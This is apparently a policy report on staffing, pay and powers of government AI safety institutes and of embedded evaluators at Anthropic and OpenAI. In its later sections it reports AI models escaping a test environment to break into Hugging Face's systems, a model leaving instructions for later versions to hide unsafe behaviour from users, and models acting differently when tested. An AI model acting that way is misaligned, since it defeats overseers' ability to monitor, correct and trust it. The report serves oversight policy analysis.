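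Revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing is needed, as Stein and colleagues partly acknowledge. If AI revenue quadrupled, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 people, even if the same companies released the same number of models. Also, about three-quarters of the FAA staff in the calculation work in its Flight Standards branch, not the branch that certifies aircraft.

Their separate estimate of the workload is more useful. They expect that, if the risks prove high, each of four demanding kinds of test could soon take 10 to 100 people working for a month on each model. With 12 major models a year, those tests alone would need the equivalent of 40 to 400 full-time staff. This supports "hundreds" as a rough figure, although the range is very wide.

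Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in the nine regimes, but they did not measure whether any of the regimes was effective. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. An arrangement that is common in dangerous industries may still work badly. They also classify aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, which is hard to reconcile with how much the FAA delegates to manufacturers.

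### Approval, competing regulators or private audits

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends an approval gate for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It compares these models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. The gate would put the burden of proof on developers and stop a dangerous model before thousands of products relied on it.

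Lenhart and Myers West think FDA-style review suits finished applications better than general-purpose models. A regulator can test whether a product that reads X-rays is accurate and safe, but may find it impossible to predict every harm from a model that people can use for almost anything. They present their report as a set of lessons and did not ask their expert group to reach a consensus.

Their objection is convincing against a gate that claims to certify a model as safe in general. It is weaker against one that tests for a short list of severe dangers, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because officials can run those tests without foreseeing every product. Reviewing only applications, however, would miss criminals who use the underlying model directly, since they would not submit anything for review.

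Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, reject licensing altogether because they think it would lead to technological stagnation. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. That would help them, but regulators would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable for a useful model, a problem the FDA's deadlines also raise.

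*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that private regulators compete for AI companies' business. The government would license several regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one but could switch. Officials would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that did not achieve them. Private regulators could attract engineers and investment that governments cannot afford. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield was affiliated with it.

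A company that chooses its regulator may choose a lenient one, as some savings institutions apparently did. Clark and Hadfield discuss the same danger in credit ratings. Since the 1970s, companies have paid for the ratings they need to sell their bonds to many regulated investors. The rating agencies rated Enron highly until its bankruptcy and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

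They answer that the government should supervise the private regulators closely and measure their results. Measuring results would be difficult for rare AI disasters, because a lax regulator could keep a clean record for years. They concede that competition could fail if only two or three companies developed a certain kind of AI. With six clients in the whole market, a private regulator might lose much of its income by upsetting one.

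A more encouraging example is an international programme in which private organisations audit medical device manufacturers under the supervision of several governments. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge the results. A market with thousands of clients can also support competition among auditors that frontier AI, with far fewer clients, cannot.

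The 2026 auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues also relies on private organisations, but it focuses on how thoroughly they can examine a company. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the next level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A company could therefore pass an audit today while hiding something important. This is a serious weakness, given how much information about MCAS never reached the FAA's specialists.

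They also propose a body to oversee the auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. It would need staff who could recognise a poor audit, so the government would still need to close an expertise gap, though perhaps a smaller one. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper plainly states what auditors cannot yet do.

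### Why speed is also a reason to start early

Rapid progress in AI is a good reason not to copy institutions that learn slowly. An AI regulator that recruited specialists as slowly as the FAA did in the 1980s would be studying systems that were no longer in use.

Waiting would make the gap harder to close, because companies keep learning. Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly, even while the rules remain general. Davies and Smakman note that British regulators mostly gained their powers gradually, in response to growing harm. They argue that governments should set up AI oversight in advance and adjust it as evidence arrives.

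Both points can be right, because some kinds of expertise last longer than others. Detailed knowledge of one model's weaknesses may be of little use after the next release, but the ability to design a test that a company cannot easily game, or to question a risk estimate that has suddenly halved, should remain useful for many models. Officials can start learning these skills before they have the power to block a release, if companies let them test real models.

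## Pay, hiring and testing at government AI institutes

The UK, the United States and the EU have hired technical staff to test AI models, but nobody has settled the standards for judging the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside a government department. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has changed its name twice, is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is the only one of the three that can punish a company.

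| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million (2025 figure, period unclear) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Unclear | Most of the 40 or so people in its AI safety unit |
| Advertised pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | Unclear | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
| Hiring | Nearly all nationalities for technical posts, plus secondees and consultants | Unclear, though a White House official favours short "tours of duty" | EU citizens, currently on one-year contracts renewable for up to six years |
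| Testing | Own research teams and ample computing power | Own scientists | Staff who build and run evaluations |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand access to models, but the law generally exempts testing before release |
| Power over companies | None | None of its own | Can order changes, impose fines and remove a model from the EU market |

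### How the British institute recruits and pays

AISI made hiring people who had worked at frontier AI developers one of its performance targets. In under three months it had recruited staff with more than 50 years of such experience between them, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists about 250 people at AISI in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Mint reported that it had more than 100 technical staff by September 2026.

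The UK government freed the AI Security Institute (AISI) from many of the usual civil service procedures. The institute can sponsor visas for technical recruits, and it tests them with coding exercises and technical interviews, according to its *Careers* page.

The AI Security Institute also pays more than the civil service normally would. Its advertisement for researchers who attack the safeguards on AI models, *Misuse Red Team*, lists five levels of pay. Each combines a base salary with a "technical allowance" worth between 63% and 101% of the base. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395. Congress gave American bank regulators their own pay scales, whereas the institute adds a large allowance to a more ordinary salary.

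AISI's employer pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary, not to the allowance paid on top. Between two job advertisements in 2026, one closing in June and the other in September, AISI raised the level 4 base by £3,160 and cut the allowance by the same amount. Total salary stayed at £85,000 to £95,000, so staff gained only about £900 a year in pension contributions. Levels 5 and 6 still pay £105,000 to £135,000, the same range advertised when AISI was called the AI Safety Institute, so pay at those levels has probably fallen behind prices.

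Former employees of AI companies may still hold shares in them. A researcher with $500,000 of shares in a developer has a stake in its next model worth several times her government salary, and the shares may be hard to sell if the company is private. AISI's job advertisements mention security vetting and the Civil Service Code, but no rule on owning shares in AI companies or testing a former employer's models. Civil servants generally have to declare outside interests, which may cover some of this. The EMA publishes its rules and its experts' declarations, and AISI could reassure outsiders by publishing its own rules.

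Copying the EMA's three-year cooling-off period would be a mistake because it would keep recruits away from the models they understand best until much of their knowledge was out of date. AISI would lose less expertise with a ban on owning shares in AI companies and a shorter period in which recruits could not assess their former employer.

### What AISI's own tests can check

AISI's Misuse Red Team tests companies' claims that their models refuse to help criminals. It writes programs that try many disguised versions of a forbidden request in search of one that works, then reports any weakness to the company, which can fix it before or after release. The team also studies whether someone could plant a hidden flaw in a model by tampering with its training data. A failed attack may only mean that the attackers were not skilled enough, so the value of the tests depends heavily on whom AISI can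 hire.

Another team investigates whether the tests are reliable. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, as a bank's traders might if they knew when an examiner would check. According to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for this team, AISI has access to several companies' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Its researchers can therefore compare how easy different companies' models are to monitor. This resembles a horizontal review of banks, and a company would struggle to do it alone because its rivals are unlikely to share their traces.

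The team may also review a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before the company decides whether to release the model. Its members run their own experiments, as the FDA's researcher-reviewers do. Someone who has trained a model to hide its abilities and then tried to detect them should be better at noticing when a company's test would have missed abilities hidden in the same way.

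Companies control much of what AISI can see. Its researchers can study the internal workings of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they need the developer's help to study those of a closed model. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos, a model it initially restricted because of the model's hacking abilities. Mint notes, however, that such arrangements are voluntary and that AISI has no enforcement power. AISI's staff also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, which may be necessary to obtain confidential information but make it harder for outsiders to learn whether a company ignored a warning.

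### A small American centre under political pressure

CAISI also tests unreleased models and works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. It has far less money than AISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. If its staff cost as much as AISI's best-paid researchers, this would pay for about 44 people and leave nothing for computing.

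The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns left within a week of his appointment in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. If the report is right, Burns was removed for having the kind of experience that AISI looks for in its recruits. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months, and the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director.

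In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

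Critics worry that political officials could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a president's staff can increase a testing unit's budget and decide which results the public sees. Publication would help outsiders judge the centre's work, but the centre has published little about its methods even when it released results. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions its assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, but these were easier to publish than a damaging result about an American company would be.

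In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. The commerce secretary lifted the restrictions after saying that the company had dealt with the government's concerns. An independent technical report from CAISI could have helped outsiders judge whether he was right.

### Strong powers and slow hiring in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers (Associated Press, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

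Counts of the staff available to use these powers vary by date and by who is included. The Commission told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total. As a rough comparison, Stein and colleagues estimated 40 to 400 full-time staff for four demanding kinds of test, and the AI Office's two units also have legal and administrative work to do.

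Pay explains part of the shortage. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. The AI Office's hiring rules also contribute, since applicants must be EU citizens and the process takes several months, during which some accept other jobs. At least two people had moved from the AI Office to AISI by autumn 2025. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the official appointed in January 2026 had worked on telecommunications policy and mobile roaming prices and had no direct experience of AI safety. He does have a doctorate in neuroscience, and running such a unit also takes skill at managing people and procedures.

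### Comparing the pay

Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, according to Transformer. This applies to people in high demand, not the average employee, but they are the people a government would most like to hire. A conservative estimate of their pay is $1 million a year.

At $1.35 to the pound, AISI's top salary is worth about $196,000, and the pension contribution adds $29,000. Developers usually pay in shares as well as salary. If the $1 million package consisted of $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares, a nonprofit evaluator that matched the salary but had no shares to offer would pay $400,000. The split and the nonprofit's pay are assumptions to illustrate how shares affect the comparison.

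| Post | Salary | Pension contribution | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, top advertised level | $196,000 | $29,000 | None | $225,000 |
| Nonprofit evaluator (assumed) | $400,000 | Not counted | None | $400,000 |
| Frontier developer (assumed split) | $400,000 | Not counted | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

The developer pays more than four times as much as AISI. It would pay nearly twice as much even if the shares became worthless, and if they tripled in value, the package would be worth $2.2 million. A nonprofit can't match the developer's pay either, although it can set its own salaries and may have plenty of money. METR, which evaluates AI models, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* page. That is seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the donors may spread it over several years.

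A pay premium like those at the American financial regulators would barely narrow the gap between AISI's pay and the developer's. The CFTC raised base pay by 20% to catch up with other regulators. The same increase in AISI's top salary would bring the package to about $264,000, about a quarter of the developer's. AISI's allowance is already a much larger supplement than the CFTC's raise. In banking, special pay addressed a different problem, since the law required agencies to keep up with each other's pay.

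A government could still afford to match developers' pay. Paying 100 researchers $1 million each would cost about £74 million a year, slightly more than AISI's annual budget but a tiny part of national spending. It would be harder to justify paying a tester several times as much as the minister in charge. A few exceptional salaries for people with rare skills might be easier to defend, but they would not help much if developers offered the same people tens of millions.

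### What might make up for lower pay

Many of AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint, so pay is not decisive for everyone. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Reuters in 2024 that its experts wanted more than a high salary and joined because they considered the work critical, Fox News reported. These accounts do not cover people who turned down jobs there. In the same article, the Italian data protection authority said it had tried to hire four AI experts and lost a dozen candidates, partly over pay.

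People who give up a large salary to study AI risks probably worry about them more than most researchers do. Mint reports that AISI's staff privately voice concern about new systems and that many want more government intervention. Their concern should make them less likely to be lenient with a developer, but it may also lead them to read an ambiguous result as a dangerous one. Publishing the test methods would let others check for this bias.

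Access to models may be a better attraction, because a company can't easily copy it. An engineer at one developer sees that company's models in great detail, while an AISI researcher can study unreleased models from several developers. AISI researchers can also publish their work and don't face product deadlines. Some have still left senior posts, which is common in research after a few years. AISI's careers page describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director.

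Short terms reduce what a recruit has to give up. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the American centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Two years at AISI's top level would cost someone on $1 million about $1.55 million in lost pay. That is a large loss, but it ends with the term, and a later employer may value the experience. Someone who left a developer last month also has unusually current knowledge. But a tester who plans to return to the industry has the same conflict of interest as a secondee, and the institute has to find a replacement after two years. The EU's one-year contracts seem to have the disadvantages of both short and long terms. They offer little security to someone moving to Brussels, yet can be extended to six years, long enough for a specialist's knowledge to become dated.

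Access and mission have probably made up for enough of the pay gap to staff one good institute with about 100 technical people. They are less certain to be enough for several larger institutes, because each would draw on the same small group of specialists willing to earn less.

### Plans to expand, and what more staff would not fix

Britain has committed the most new money. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The budget also includes £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that a new £165 million biosecurity initiative, which includes a £100 million laboratory, will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.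 Valued at the companies' own prices, this support could exceed the government's contribution. If the laboratory comes to rely on the credits, it may hesitate to publish anything that would upset the companies.

A US House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would make CAISSI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew what the centre would require. For the EU, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission has advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, which depend on the budget and include lawyers and paralegals as well as technology specialists (European Commission's *Job opportunities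 within the AI Office* (2026)).

More staff would not give these institutes information that companies keep to themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to strengthen the US government's own capacity, but note that much of the best information on how far AI has automated AI research stays inside the companies. They want companies to share this information voluntarily, and would limit legal disclosure duties to narrower matters such as how companies manage risks and what incidents occur. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This would narrow the information gap, but someone at the department would still have to recognise a weak risk assessment, and CAISSI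 in its present state could probably check only a few assessments.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing New York Times reporting, notes that it was uncertain whether the EU could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. The EU would have faced the same legal uncertainty with a team of 160 as with a team of 40.

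CAISI provides the strongest case for tackling political interference before skills shortages. Paying its scientists more would not have stopped the White House from removing a director, and their reports would be of little use to the public if nobody released them. A law could protect the centre by fixing the director's term and requiring it to publish each assessment with sensitive details removed. Officials could still withhold funding, but they would have to do so openly.

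The EU AI Office's shortage of skilled people looks more serious than political control, since it already has the power to demand documents and models. AISI has more of the skills but can only ask for access, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Giving AISI a right to test models before release would fix this, but companies might then share less beyond what the law required.

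## Outside evaluators and delegated audits at AI companies

Outsiders other than government institutes also test unreleased AI models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise the same day.

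### Why evaluators want to see the training

An evaluator who receives only a finished model can give it tasks and record what it does. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that this will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training, including intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints), the behaviour that training rewarded, and the company's response to warning signs.

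UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the final version could easily have missed this.

Outsiders have already found problems on short visits. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another research group. Both accounts are METR's own, but a company can usually confirm whether a vulnerability is real.

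A short visit is less suited to reconstructing a complicated incident. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

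### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. METR's staff already know how to test models, so the arrangement mainly addresses their lack of information about Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

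Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries evaluators who also work with other companies could leak details of its architecture, but says it generally tries to share those details when the need is great enough. Sharing them could matter because a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning it writes down, and therefore how easily anyone can monitor it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the six evaluators to ask colleagues for a second opinion.

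METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic seems to have compromised to reach these terms. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets.

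Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. A favourable review from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than one from the middle tier, because readers would not know whether Anthropic had blocked an unfavourable one.

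### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible or to protect security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

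METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. They have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

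Goodfire's work is less like an audit. Its researchers will study models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and correct training, and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Assessing a possible buyer independently is awkward, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

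| Evaluator and host | Team | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Promised as ongoing | No veto, redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Six weeks | Findings, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

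Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' tasks are narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

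This could deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning is unlikely to tell the evaluator if the company will learn that she asked to talk. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He knew outside investigations well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a dispute with the company.

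OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had none to follow either.

### What reaches the public

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. For example, if an employee said that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, and no record of it survived, readers might learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not that the statement concerned a monitor.

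A November 2026 METR report gives some idea of how redactions work in practice. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It based this on employee interviews and on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but METR could still publish its main conclusion.

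This work was separate from the embedded team's and was not a hard test of Anthropic's openness. One of the company's founders said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome faster progress. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its safety commitments would be a better test.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how managers handled a warning, especially if it lets the company release a model before the public hears of the finding.

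### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It could therefore survive financially without a company's goodwill, but it could not do the same work without the company's cooperation. California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

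Social ties could have a similar effect. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic published its terms a month after he wrote, but a right to publish does not remove this problem. The problem is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule does not cover friendships.

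Anthropic is also developing commercial evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of Britain's AISI. The investment could train many people who do not work for a developer. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the models it evaluates. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include financial independence from the company they assess, which may be hard to reconcile with a joint investment this large.

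Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An evaluator would then be less likely to lose its income by upsetting one company. The pool would work best if contributions were compulsory and someone other than the companies assigned the evaluators.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

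Anthropic argues that regulators put examiners inside large banks because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It says AI companies need something similar, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can compel answers, and the regulator can impose penalties | None |
| Continuity | Up to five years at one bank under the OCC's rotation policy | Promised as ongoing |
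| Who can end the arrangement | The regulator | No law requires Anthropic to continue it |
| Publication | Findings mostly confidential | METR can publish, subject to redactions |

Bank regulators and AI companies' outside evaluators differ most in legal authority. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank regulators can stop a line of business, restrict growth, replace managers or, in extreme cases, close the bank. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), Amodei's evaluators can only investigate and report. OpenAI's agreements also cover investigation and publication, but not approval of a model's training or release. Hill said that an arrangement looks like an internal compliance department if the company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

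Her criticism is strong, though METR's right to publish makes it more than a compliance department. Bank examiners rarely have that right, and their legal powers did not save Silicon Valley Bank, because they acted too late. A published warning can also reach officials who do have power over the company. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a public warning takes time to work, and a company can release a model in the meantime.

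Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, similarly told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can make sure a developer knows about a risk before it decides whether to release a model. Such a warning helps when the developer has overlooked the risk, but not when it already knows about the risk and accepts it.

Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag that six people could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners weakens the company's case. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, and reviewers still worried that it had too few specialists. An AI company has fewer products to check than Boeing has aircraft parts, but six people will have to leave a lot unexamined. If evaluators published a list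 of what they did not examine, readers could at least see the gaps.

METR's team at Anthropic has more continuity than OpenAI's evaluators. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so its staff started with some knowledge of the company. If an outsider needs a year to understand a complicated company, as an examiner may at a large bank, Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are too short for that. Short projects suit narrow questions better, such as whether one set of tests can detect deception.

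A bank can complain about its examiners but cannot send them away. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Ending the arrangement openly would embarrass Anthropic, so a more realistic danger may be that METR loses access gradually, for example because managers stop inviting evaluators to important meetings. METR has proposed that developers be open about limits on access, which would make such a loss harder to hide.

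### How far the comparison with the FAA's delegation holds

Embedded evaluation may resemble the FAA's delegation of certification work to company units (ODA), but the AI arrangement is better in one respect. Boeing employs the members of its unit and decides their pay, while METR employs the evaluators at Anthropic, so an Anthropic manager who dislikes a finding cannot deny its author a promotion.

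But a finding by Boeing's unit has legal force, while nobody has to accept METR's findings. Anthropic can release a model even after a critical report, and a favourable report is not government approval. A mistake by METR could still give people false confidence in a model, and politicians may be tempted to treat its reports as a substitute for public oversight.

The FAA can also audit the unit's work and withdraw the unit's authority. No public body oversees METR in this way. CAISI lacks the legal powers to do so, and the EU AI Office has few technical staff and uncertain authority over models before release.

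To turn embedded evaluation into something like ODA, a government would have to decide what evaluators should check, authorise them, and repeat a sample of their work. Its staff would also need to read the unredacted reports, because readers of the published version cannot judge whether a company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. The history of MCAS shows that officials would also need prompt notice of changes.

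### California's laws and the White House Accord

California has begun to set rules for private evaluators. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards for "independent verification organizations", the private bodies that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Standards could help the state exclude organizations that are incompetent or have conflicts of interest. A registry alone does less because it lists evaluators without showing whether their work is good.

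Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether companies developing the most powerful AI systems should have to host embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. The second question may matter more, because if the law required embedded evaluators but did not define an audit, a company could comply by hosting a small team with a narrow task.

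Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run mainly for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law measures. FAA audits of manufacturers often found only minor paperwork problems, and AI audits could do the same if the rules reward completed forms. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality, which would make superficial audits easier to spot.

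More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety employees, and to leave evaluators full editorial control. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI yet does all of this. Anthropic gives only one group close to that level of access, while OpenAI has chosen four groups but restricts what they can see.

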